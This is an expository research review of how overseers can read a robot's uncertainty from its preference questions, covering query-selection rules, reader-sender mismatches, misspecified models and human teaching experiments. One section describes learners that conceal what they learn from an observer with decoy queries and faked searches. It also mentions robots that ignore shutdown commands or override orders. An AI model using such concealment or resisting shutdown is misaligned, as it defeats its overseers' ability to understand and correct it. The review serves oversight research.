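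The same reasoning suggests that one question can often serve both aims. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions, each with a different best path. If it shows the person those two paths, the averages and spreads in the question exactly match those in its belief. If the person makes no mistakes, they will pick the path that is best under their own reward function, so the question is also as informative as a two-way question can be.

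Reading a robot's uncertainty from its questions becomes harder as it learns. Once the reward functions it still considers possible lead to almost the same behaviour, a question that accurately reflected its belief would show the person two paths they could hardly tell apart. The answer would provide almost no information, so a robot that chooses questions to gain information will show more extreme paths than it would ever follow in actual use. An overseer who took these paths as a picture of its behaviour would overestimate its uncertainty.

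The available questions can also limit how revealing the robot's choice is. In the journal version, the robot picks from a finite list that Habibian and colleagues made by adding random variations to a path and pairing the results. Most pairs differ at least a little in every feature, so the list may not include one that varies height and holds stacking constant.

Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims by having the robot pick the question with the highest value of

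expected information gain + λ × probability the person gives to the robot's real belief

The designer sets λ. When λ is 0, the robot asks purely informative questions, and when λ is very high, it asks purely revealing ones. The first term is in bits and the second is a probability. With two possible answers, neither can exceed 1, so λ = 1 gives them roughly similar weight. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with that value.

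For the dish example, suppose the overseer assigns the correct conclusion, that height is in doubt, a probability of 0.5 after question A, 0.8 after question C and 1 after question B. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.27 for A, 1.21 for C and 1.04 for B, so the robot still asks question A. It asks C if λ is between about 1.2 and 1.9, and B if λ is higher. The robot's choice therefore depends on how well the overseer can interpret a compromise such as question C, as well as on the designer's choice of λ. If the overseer gave the correct conclusion a probability of only 0.6 after question C, the robot would not ask C at any value of λ.

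### Why the questions should become more revealing

Habibian and colleagues also prove that a robot using the combined rule will move towards purely revealing questions over time. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that every answer is consistent with them. Each new question then adds less information than it would have earlier, because the robot already has some of the information the answer would provide. As the expected gain approaches zero, the choice of question comes to depend only on the second term, which measures how revealing each question is.

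A finite list of questions guarantees that the gain eventually reaches zero, which diminishing returns alone do not. If a person always gives the same answer to the same question, a list of 200 two-way questions can yield at most 200 bits in total, so at some point the robot will have learned everything it can from the list. The journal version specifies a finite list, while the 2021 preprint does not.

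Without such a limit, the gain need not fade. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, studied a learner that can invent new options freely. They assumed that a person is equally likely to make a mistake however similar the options are. The best question then yields the same amount of information no matter how many the learner has already asked. If the person picks the wrong one of two options 10 per cent of the time, every question can yield about 0.53 bits. If they never make mistakes, as in the proof by Habibian and colleagues, every question can yield a full bit. The learner keeps halving the remaining possibilities, like someone searching for a number, and the most informative question is also easy to read.

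Under the standard model, the gain fades for a different reason. People make more mistakes on similar options, and once the remaining reward functions are close together, they all imply nearly the same probability for each answer. The conclusion that questions become more revealing may therefore hold in cases the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't establish how soon the change happens, which depends on λ and the available questions.

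Once the robot is certain, its most revealing question shows two paths that both match the behaviour it has learned. The robot may still be wrong because, as Habibian and colleagues point out, the person may have answered some questions incorrectly or changed their mind. The person's choice between two identical paths carries no information, so it can't correct the error. But the overseer can see what the robot intends to do and decide not to use the robot.

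### The simulations

Habibian and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to learn how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In the other, a car had to learn how fast to drive and how far to stay from obstacles and from the centre of the lane. In each task, 100 simulated users with randomly chosen preferences answered 20 questions each. Users could pick either path or say "I don't know". When both paths were equally good, they said "I don't know" 46 per cent of the time.

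There were four kinds of robot. One picked questions at random, one asked informative questions, one asked revealing questions, and one used the combined rule with λ = 1. The simulated users remembered the last three questions. The researchers measured how far each user's picture of the robot's belief was from the truth. They also measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse its learned behaviour is than the best behaviour, according to the user's own preferences. The results for the robot arm after 20 questions were:

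| Type of question | Error in the user's picture of the robot | Robot's regret | Share of users who said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative | 0.73 | Below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined | 0.39 | Below 0.01 | 33% |

Informative questions did not help users understand the robot any better than random questions did. Revealing questions cut users' error by almost half but taught the robot no faster than random ones. On each measure, the combined rule did about as well as the better of the two methods, and neither small difference was statistically significant. Habibian and colleagues report the same pattern for the car.

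They also describe the combined questions as slightly easier to answer than the informative ones. The final results for the robot arm don't support this, as 33 per cent of users could not answer a combined question and 30 per cent could not answer an informative one. This difference was not significant either.

All four robots ended with low regret, so the informative and combined questions mainly helped the robot learn faster. The users' understanding differed much more. But a user who saw only revealing questions still had an error of 0.37. Three remembered questions were not enough to convey the robot's belief precisely, even to a user who interpreted them exactly as the robot expected.

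The researchers then varied λ, the weight on revealing questions, from 0.5 to 1,000 in the robot arm task. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the users' error from 0.390 to 0.328 and increased the robot's regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At 100, the robot learned more slowly still, with a regret of 0.020, and the users understood it no better, with an error of 0.345.

The simulated users' error depended heavily on how many questions they remembered. With λ = 1, users who remembered only the latest question did not improve over the 20 questions. The final error was 0.358 for users who remembered three questions, 0.288 for five and 0.258 for ten, but it rose to 0.300 for users who remembered all 20. It probably rose because the simulated users treat the robot's belief as fixed over the questions they remember. They give the first question as much weight as the last, so uncertainty that the robot has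 since resolved misleads them.

Small differences in these results mean little. Both sets of tests include the setting with λ = 1 and a memory of three questions, and its error was 0.390 in one set and 0.358 in the other.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated users interpret questions with the same model that the revealing and combined robots use to choose them, so the low error for revealing questions is largely a result of the design. The simulations show that the robot can satisfy both aims if overseers read questions in the assumed way, but not whether overseers actually read them that way. Habibian and colleagues say that they controlled how the simulated users behaved, and they also tested the method with people.

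The same limitation affects the poor result for informative questions. The simulated users expected each question to resemble the robot's behaviour, but an informative robot does not choose questions for that resemblance. The researchers did not test a user who knew that the robot was maximising information gain. Such a user might have done better. In the work by Keurulainen and colleagues, the simulated customer knew the website's choice rule and could recover at least the outline of the website's beliefs from informative questions. But question A shows that this knowledge will not always help, because some informative questions are equally useful to robots with different doubts, and no overseer could tell those robots apart from the question alone.

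### Stating the doubt in words

A robot could avoid the conflict by saying what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations that take it into account. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues add a similar statement to a comparison between two paths and ask the person to focus on the named feature. The overseer then doesn't have to infer the robot's uncertainty from the paths, so the robot can vary other features without misleading the overseer.

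However, the request to focus on one feature can bring back the problem with question B. Merker and colleagues tested it in two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. A simulated person first gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. When the robot named a feature, the person answered as though no other feature existed. With one neglected feature, the robot's behaviour improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

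The robot had learned from the answers that the neglected feature mattered, but not how much compared with the others. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the weights on features the person had demonstrated well had to shrink. When the person had neglected two features, the robot did about as well with the statements as without them.

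The robot did better when it aimed its questions at the neglected features but let the person weigh everything in their answers. It kept what it had learned about the well-demonstrated features, discarded what it believed about the neglected ones, and chose questions by information gain. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, its behaviour scored 13 per cent higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11 per cent higher after ten. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could begin by directing attention to the neglected feature and widen the focus as it learns, but have not tested this.

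If the robot states its doubts in words, the statement also depends on how it diagnoses them. The robot flags a feature as possibly neglected if its value varies widely between a person's demonstrations. In the simulations, it sometimes flagged a feature that the person had demonstrated well. It then discarded what it had learned about that feature and behaved worse until new answers made up for the loss. If it had told an overseer that it was unsure, the statement would have been true, but only because the robot had discarded what it knew.

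## Theory: how the reading of questions can fail

Habibian and colleagues' simulated users read each question exactly as the robot expected. A real overseer may misjudge why a robot asks a particular question, and some learners have reason to conceal what they are finding out. A robot can also be wrong about something without being uncertain, and then it has no reason to ask about it. Theorists have studied each of these problems, though mostly in settings other than an overseer reading a robot's questions.

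### Assuming the wrong kind of sender

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a person (the sender) who shows a robot (the reader) what they want. They compared two mistakes the robot can make: reading a literal sender pedagogically and reading a pedagogic sender literally.

In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic walker always takes the grass to make the point. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being acceptable, and a pedagogic robot gives zero. (The dishes example, with its 1/3 and 1/7, has the same structure.)

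To compare the four pairings, let the robot pay a penalty equal to the square of the probability it gave to the wrong answer:

| Walker | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Reading a literal walker pedagogically costs more than four times as much as reading a pedagogic walker literally. Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings fall in this order, ties aside, in any game where sender and reader share a payoff. Write S₀ and S₁ for the literal and pedagogic senders, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic readers, and U for the payoff. Then

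U(S₁, R₁) ≥ U(S₁, R₀) ≥ U(S₀, R₀) ≥ U(S₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to S₁, so no other reader, including R₀, does better with S₁.
- S₁ is an improvement on S₀ for a sender facing R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with S₁ as with S₀.
- R₀ is the best response to S₀, so R₁ cannot do better with S₀.

The theorem requires the reader to respond as well as possible, but the pedagogic sender only has to do no worse than the literal one, which allows for a good deal of human irrationality. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gaps, and some can be zero. If the robot on the path only had to name the likelier answer, the literal and pedagogic robots would tie, because both would say "not acceptable" after seeing the pavement. In this example, a pedagogic reading does harm only through misplaced confidence.

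### The test with people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for its own score. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

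Literal and pedagogic robots then had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with those who were. But with the teaching group, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot (slightly better, though not significantly), which the theorem does not predict. When simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. So the problem was that real people who were trying to teach did not behave as the model predicted, even though it was a leading model from cognitive science with settings chosen to match these same data.

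One possible reason is that some people in the teaching group were acting literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were. When the researchers simulated a teaching group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot's accuracy was also 90 per cent when they instead let each simulated person switch between literal and pedagogic moves as often as the matching real person seemed to.

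This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot was also more robust to them.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A better model of the sender does not necessarily fix the problem. When the researchers gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's moves far better, its inferences did not improve. They also proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences.

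The proof uses nine abstract observations, which could equally be questions from robots. Suppose robots that are unsure about height ask three of the questions, two that vary only height and one mixed question that varies both height and stacking. Robots that are unsure about stacking ask the other six, two mixed and four that vary only stacking. In Model 1, each kind of robot asks a mixed question a third of the time, which matches the observed proportions exactly. Model 2 is the same except that robots unsure about stacking ask mixed questions two thirds of the time. The nine questions are four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

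Now an overseer uses each model to infer the doubt behind each question, starting from even odds. Only the three mixed questions leave any room for error. Under Model 1, each has a probability of 1/2 of coming from either kind of robot, so the overseer gives the three correct doubts a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Under Model 2, the probability is 1/3 for a height doubt and 2/3 for a stacking doubt, and the joint probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. The model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result, but the data it lists give 0.148.)

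Model 2 gives better inferences here because the overseer's even prior is wrong. Two thirds of the questions came from robots with a stacking doubt, and Model 2's mistake happens to offset the error in the prior. With the correct prior, Model 1 would be better at inferring doubts as well as at predicting questions. But even with the correct prior, a model can be better at predicting questions and worse at inferring doubts. It might predict very well how fast the arm moves in each question, which has no bearing on the robot's doubts, and be wrong about which features the robot varies.

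The best reply comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They confirm that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a very large error in the reward function a robot infers. However, the proof's example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the inferred weights is at most a fixed multiple of the model's error, so improving the model lowers the limit on the inference error. Their experiments, with simulated biases and with real people's play in a video game, fit this more hopeful result.

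Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a weight rises, it never becomes more likely again. A robot's questions may break this rule. Suppose a robot favours more informative questions, and the overseer wants to infer the probability the robot gives to "the person wants the dishes low". As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the robot's uncertainty about height rises and then falls, so a question about stacking becomes less likely and then more likely again. If the overseer infers only how uncertain the robot is about height, the stacking question becomes steadily less likely as that uncertainty grows, and the condition can hold. The guarantee could therefore cover how uncertain the robot is about height, but not which height it thinks the person prefers.

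### Applying the ranking to an overseer

Milli and Dragan prove their ranking for people who teach robots. Extending the theorem to an overseer who reads a robot's questions requires the same conditions. If the payoff is how accurately the overseer pictures the robot's belief, the robot and the overseer must both be working towards that accuracy. The overseer must also respond as well as possible, which means fully knowing the choice rule they assume and starting from the right prior.

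A robot that maximises information gain does not share this payoff, but the part of the ranking that matters most to an overseer still holds, because S₀ can be any sender. If a literal overseer responds as well as possible to a literal robot, a pedagogic overseer cannot do better, whatever the robot's goal. The claim that a pedagogic robot is an improvement does depend on shared payoff, because it requires the robot's questions to be at least as clear to a literal overseer as a literal robot's. The revealing robots of Habibian and colleagues choose questions for a person who compares features, so their questions might not help an overseer who reasons from information gain.

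The choice of payoff can also reverse the ranking. Habibian and colleagues use the probability given to the truth as the score. Under that score, with a literal walker in the grass example, a literal robot would average 0.67 and a pedagogic robot 0.75. The score rewards overconfidence because a reader can expect to score highest by putting all the probability on the most likely answer, rather than by stating honest probabilities. A designer who compared overseers by this score would favour the overconfident one.

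The ranking favours a literal reading when an overseer doesn't know which kind of robot they have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) similarly finds that some ways of being wrong about which options a person could have chosen do much more harm than others, so a designer can deliberately err towards the milder ones. An overseer can make the same kind of mistake when a robot picks its question from a short list. If the list contains no pure height question but the overseer thinks it does, they will read too much into a mixed question.

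A good reply in defence of pedagogic reading is that designers can choose what kind of sender a robot is, because they write its choice rule, whereas nobody can make a crowd of people teach consistently. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) built both a teacher and a learner for a simulated block-stacking task. Suppose a green block is next to a red one and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block over would leave it near the red one as well, so a pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one. The teacher was trained with a reward for being able to infer its own goal from its own movements, and the learner had a similar reward. The matched pair learned faster and with less ambiguity than a standard pair, especially from few demonstrations. Small mismatches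 between teacher and learner need not prevent this, given the continuity that Wang and colleagues proved. But both teacher and learner were programs, and a human overseer would still have to learn how the robot chooses.

### A learner that hides what it learns

A sender may prefer that observers learn nothing. In *Private Sequential Learning* (2018), Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu study a learner that wants to find a number without letting an eavesdropper find it. One of their examples is a firm that tests prices before a product launch while a competitor watches. The number lies between 0 and 1, and the learner can ask whether it is at least a given value. The eavesdropper knows the learner's method and sees the questions, but not the answers.

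The fastest method is to keep halving the range. If the number is 0.3, the learner asks about 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125. The eavesdropper can infer every answer except the last from the question that follows it. The move down from 0.5 to 0.25 shows that the first answer was no, and the move up to 0.375 shows that the second was yes. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, note that an eavesdropper who guesses the learner's last question will miss the number by at most the width of the learner's final interval.

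Halving takes log₂(1/ε) questions, which is 10 if ε is 1/1,024. At the other extreme, the learner could ask about every multiple of ε. These questions would reveal nothing about the number, because they would be the same whatever it was, but the learner would have to ask 1,023 of them.

A compromise is to divide the range into L equal segments, find out which one contains the number, and then ask matching questions in all of them. The eavesdropper sees L identical searches and has a 1 in L chance of picking the real one. With four segments this takes 35 questions. Tsitsiklis and colleagues found a cheaper method and proved that the smallest possible number of questions, N, satisfies

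max{log₂(1/ε), log₂(δ/ε) + 2L − 4} ≤ N ≤ log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L

Here the eavesdropper wants to narrow the number to an interval of width δ. With L = 4 and δ = 1/4, N lies between 12 and 16, so concealment adds at most six questions to the original ten. In general it adds at most 2L questions.

In the method that needs fewer questions, the learner first asks 2L questions that mark out L tiny intervals, each of width ε, spread evenly over the range. If the number is in one of them, the learner has found it and then fakes a search somewhere else, using coin tosses in place of answers. Otherwise, it searches for the number, so the eavesdropper can never be certain that the search was real.

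In practice, an eavesdropper who assumed that it was would nearly always be right. If all numbers are equally likely, the chance that the number lies in one of four intervals of width 1/1,024 is about 0.4 per cent. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It arises because their guarantee covers eavesdroppers who must allow for every possible number, however unlikely.

| Method (ε = 1/1,024, L = 4) | Questions | What the eavesdropper can work out |
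|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | The number, almost as precisely as the learner |
| Halving with bluffs | 16 | Nothing for certain, but the last question is almost always close |
| Halving in four segments at once | 35 | Four equally likely places |
| Every multiple of ε | 1,023 | Nothing |

Against an eavesdropper who plays the odds, Xu and colleagues show that the learner needs about

log₂(1/(Lδ)) + L log₂(δ/ε)

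questions, give or take a few multiples of L. For L = 4 and δ = 1/4, that is about 32. If the eavesdropper wants to get within a much narrower interval, with δ = 1/64, it is about 20. The formula has two parts because the learner can search openly at first. Until it has narrowed the range to Lδ, here 1/16, its questions are too coarse to help the eavesdropper. After that, it has to hide each halving among L alternatives. An observer who suspects this kind of concealment should therefore trust the early questions more than the late ones.

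The researchers extend their results to answers that are sometimes wrong, as people's answers are. The learner then needs more questions, by a factor that depends on how often the answers are wrong, but concealment is still possible. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (2023) applies the idea to a system that trains a model by sending queries to many outside users. The learner mixes its real queries with decoys that follow a false trail. If it sends 30 real queries and 70 decoys, an eavesdropper who judges each trail by its share of the queries will be 70 per cent confident in the false one.

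An overseer is better placed than these eavesdroppers. They usually know the number already, because it stands for what they want, and they are trying to find out how far the learner has narrowed it down. Decoys could mislead them about this if they saw only the questions. A learner that already knows the number is below 0.5 and asks about 0.8 will seem more uncertain than it is. But an overseer who also sees the answers can tell that an earlier answer had settled the matter. In the four-segment method, they could pick out 24 of the 35 questions as pointless in this way. A learner that maximises information gain would never ask those 24, so a run of pointless questions is itself a warning that the learner has some other aim. (Whether current language models ask cooperatively is an empirical matter, on which tests of their questions bear.)

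*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model by Canetti and Karchmer in which an observer sees every question and answer but still cannot learn what the learner learns. To anyone with realistic computing power, the exchange looks like one that a simple program could have produced from random examples, so the observer can extract no more from it than from such examples. The method is therefore useful only for problems that are too hard to learn from random examples. It also hides which family of rules the learner was considering, which an overseer would want to know.

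Anand and colleagues also consider learners with a private source of information. In one case, public examples narrow a secret string of bits to 2^k candidates, and the learner uses its private source to find the right one. With k = 10, an observer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the string. A robot that has learned from demonstrations the overseer never saw is in a similar position, even though it isn't trying to hide anything. The overseer's advantage from seeing the answers to the robot's questions depends on those answers making up most of what the robot knows.

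### Doubts the learner does not have

Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that the person wants the dishes carried high, but the person wants them low. The robot is also evenly split between two views about stacking. As in the first dishes example, each question shows two paths whose scores differ by 2. A stacking question is worth 0.47 bits to this robot and a height question only 0.02, so it asks about stacking. If the person's first two answers agree, a third stacking question would be worth 0.04 bits. If the designer has told the robot to stop when every question is worth less than 0.05 bits, it stops after the second answer.

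The robot never asks about height, although three answers in favour of the lower path would have raised its probability for "low" from 1 per cent to about 80. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of the right answer would have asked exactly the same questions, because expected information gain depends here on how sure the robot is and not on whether it is right. So would a robot with no height feature in its model, like the earlier robot that had no stacking feature:

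| Robot | Value of a height question | Questions the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent sure of "low" (right) | 0.02 bits | Two about stacking |
| 99 per cent sure of "high" (wrong) | 0.02 bits | Two about stacking |
| Has no height feature | 0 bits | Two about stacking |

Without the stopping rule, the first two robots would ask about height in their fourth question if the answers about stacking kept agreeing, but the robot with no height feature would never ask about it.

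If the robot finishes its questions without asking about height, the overseer can rule out that it is evenly split about height, because an evenly split robot would have asked. Suppose the overseer initially gave a probability of 60 per cent to an evenly split robot, 30 per cent to one that was sure and right, and 5 per cent each to one that was sure and wrong and one with no height feature. After the silence, the probability that the robot is right rises from 30 per cent to 75. This is good news on balance, but the probability of the most dangerous cases, errors that the robot will never ask about, also rises, from 10 per cent to 25.

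*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains why tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. A robot's belief covers which of its hypotheses is correct, but not the possibility that none of them is. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table, so the robot will interpret the push as evidence about some feature it does have.

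Statisticians call such a model misspecified, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as unable to reproduce the true results under any setting of its parameters. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner seeking information may never discover that its model is misspecified. The learner can run either of two experiments. Under its model, the result of experiment 1 depends on an unknown quantity, and the result of experiment 2 averages zero whatever that quantity is. The true average for experiment 2 is not zero, so running it would expose the error at once. But the learner always picks experiment 1, because it expects experiment 2 to reveal nothing about the unknown quantity. The robot with no height feature is in the same position.

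A misspecified learner can also ask the wrong questions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that information gain may favour experiments that look informative under the assumed model but turn out to be less informative than expected. An overseer who saw a robot keep asking about stacking might conclude that stacking was hard to learn, when in fact the person's answers depended on a height difference the robot could not represent.

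More answers do not necessarily correct such an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from their instructions. The paper finds that if the robot's reward model or prior is wrong, its belief may not converge on the truth, and the robot may then ignore a command to shut down.

### Can a learner notice what it is missing?

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain what the person does. If the person's pushes look close to random under every hypothesis, the robot infers that its model is missing something and gives those pushes less weight. This estimate could give an overseer a warning that questions alone do not. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may still explain a push fairly well with the wrong feature and treat the rest as noise. This happens more easily with a richer model, and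 only a lot of varied input from the person will reveal the mismatch.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) propose a different check. Their robot infers what a person wants from their orders and may override an order it believes is mistaken. In simulations, robots with missing features overrode orders too often, while robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Some set of weights on the robot's features can nearly always justify a single order. If a robot checks its first ten orders one at a time and finds several that no weights can justify, it is probably missing a feature and should obey.

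This check would work less well for a robot that asks people to compare two paths. An order picks one action out of many (ten in these simulations), so it can easily conflict with everything the robot considers possible. Either answer to a two-way comparison will fit some set of weights, so the robot would have to find contradictions across many answers. If it always shows paths at the same height, a missing height feature will never cause a contradiction.

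To find such a gap, a learner has to ask questions that are uninformative according to its own model. Ma and colleagues built a system that does this deliberately. It proposes a change to its model together with an experiment whose result the current model would explain poorly. It abandons the current model only when the results favour an alternative so strongly that a false alarm is unlikely. They tested it on simulated physical systems. In 200 cases, the true mechanism was one it could not propose. It recognised this in 88 per cent of them and wrongly settled on a model it could express in 5.5 per cent.

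Nobody has shown that this works as well with people, whose answers are noisier and who tire of questions. Robots like those of Merker and colleagues, which detect poorly taught features, can revisit a feature they had treated as settled, but only if it is already in their model. An overseer who cares about carrying height therefore can't rely on the robot to ask about it, and should have the robot carry some dishes and watch how high it holds them.

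## Laboratory experiments: how people interpret chosen examples and questions

The overseers in these models are ideal or simulated reasoners, but a real overseer brings habits from dealing with other people. Psychologists know most about how people interpret examples a teacher has chosen. They have also run some experiments on questions, including a few that test whether people can tell what someone knows, or wants to find out, from how that person looks for information.

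### Examples from a teacher

Shafto and colleagues tested their model of teaching on 73 undergraduates, using a game in which a learner guesses the size and position of a rectangle on a board. The teacher, who can see the rectangle, marks points to help, and the learner sees whether each point is inside or outside. In the experiment, teachers picked points for an imaginary learner, and learners saw points that the experimenters had generated and attributed to a teacher.

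The 18 students who taught put most of their inside points in the corners. The researchers divided each rectangle into nine parts and compared the density of points in the four corner parts with the density elsewhere. The corners accounted for 0.87 of the combined density, compared with 0.5 for random points. Points outside the rectangle clustered near its edge. Both choices fit the model, because points in opposite corners show a learner how far the rectangle extends and points just beyond the edge rule out larger rectangles.

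Learners who saw two inside points, and believed that a teacher had chosen them, drew rectangles with the points near the corners. The students who had already taught did this, and so did 26 others who had not. A third group of 29 picked two points themselves and asked whether the points were inside. They showed no significant preference for drawing rectangles with the points near the corners, which makes sense because they had picked the points without knowing where the rectangle was.

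The third group saw different points and also had a different reason for them, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. The expectation of corners also didn't always hold. When one point was inside and the other outside, students who had taught still tended to put the inside point near a corner, but students who had not taught did the opposite. Shafto and colleagues suggest that teaching first may have affected how people learned. An overseer might similarly interpret a robot's questions better after trying to choose some, but nobody in this experiment interpreted another person's questions.

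A second experiment did separate the effect of the examples from the effect of people's beliefs about how they were chosen. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students a set of 27 cards showing lines of different lengths, most close to the average. Each student picked three cards to teach someone else the range. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw would most often produce three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong with them. Some saw a teacher's selection and others saw a random draw. In each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and told the rest that the lines were random.

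People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of new lines, as the model predicts, since a teacher would have shown them the extremes. The narrowest range came from people who saw random lines but thought a teacher had picked them. Random lines tend to cluster around the average, and these people took the edges of the cluster as the limits. A short paragraph of instructions was enough to make them interpret a literal sender as a pedagogical one, which is the worst mismatch in Milli and Dragan's ranking.

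In a third experiment, Shafto and colleagues used causal concepts, in which the learner must work out which features of a thing cause which others. They report that the model fit people's choices and conclusions well in all three experiments.

In a later study, *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 151 people each make necklaces of ten orange and green beads to teach sets of three short patterns. Some necklaces are much easier to misread than others. For example, two necklaces contain the same three patterns, but one also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the other fits 46. Teachers made simpler necklaces than chance would produce, as the teaching model predicts. Another 295 people then tried to recover the patterns. They did better with necklaces from the model than with random ones, and best with necklaces from human teachers, so the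 model leaves out something that helps learners.

Ham and colleagues think that the teachers expected learners to read a necklace from left to right, and a version of the model that included this expectation fit the teachers' choices best. A robot that used only the teaching model to choose revealing questions could miss such conventions. For example, an overseer shown two paths might assume that the robot currently favours the first, although nothing in its choice rule implies this.

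### What the teacher left out

Trust in a teacher can also stop people from looking further. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, describe a 2011 study in which Bonawitz and colleagues gave children a toy with several functions that were not obvious. An adult who knew the toy taught some of the children one function. Other children watched an adult unfamiliar with the toy accidentally set off the same function. The children who were taught then explored the toy less. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes another comparison from the same research. Children who had seen a demonstration concentrated almost entirely on the function they were shown, while children who had seen none were more likely to discover several.

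The children's behaviour makes sense if they drew a conclusion from what the teacher left out. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues explain in *Not by number alone* that a learner who sees a helpful, knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function will infer that there is only one, because such a teacher would have shown any others. An accidental demonstration doesn't support this inference, because the adult wasn't trying to show everything.

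A pedagogic overseer who sees the dishes robot ask only about height similarly concludes that the robot has no other doubts about stacking. The overseer could then end the tests too soon and miss other doubts, as the children missed the toy's other functions.

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a new toy with four functions. Teaching led them to explore the target function more deeply, but it reduced their discovery of the other functions only when the teacher had also demonstrated the target. Children seem to need a chosen example, not just a helpful teacher, before they draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out.

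Adults can take a teacher's ignorance into account when they judge his teaching. Bass and colleagues showed 1,024 people a cartoon in which a man discovers some or all of a gadget's four functions and then demonstrates some or all of those he found. People rated his teaching on a seven-point scale. They rated him higher for demonstrating two functions when he knew only those two than when he knew all four.

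However, people did not at first fully allow for the man's limited knowledge. They rated his teaching before and after answering questions about what he had discovered and how good his intentions were. When he knew only one function and had demonstrated it, his rating rose by an average of 0.77 points. An overseer might need a similar reminder that a robot can't ask about a feature it doesn't have. The cartoon also showed what the man knew, whereas an overseer is trying to infer what the robot knows.

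### Showing and doing

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them.

Suppose the goal is up and to the right, and another possible goal is at the lower right. Going up first and then right makes the destination clear sooner than going right first, although both routes are equally long. Across two of the goals, people who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal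 that they were now heading straight for the goal.

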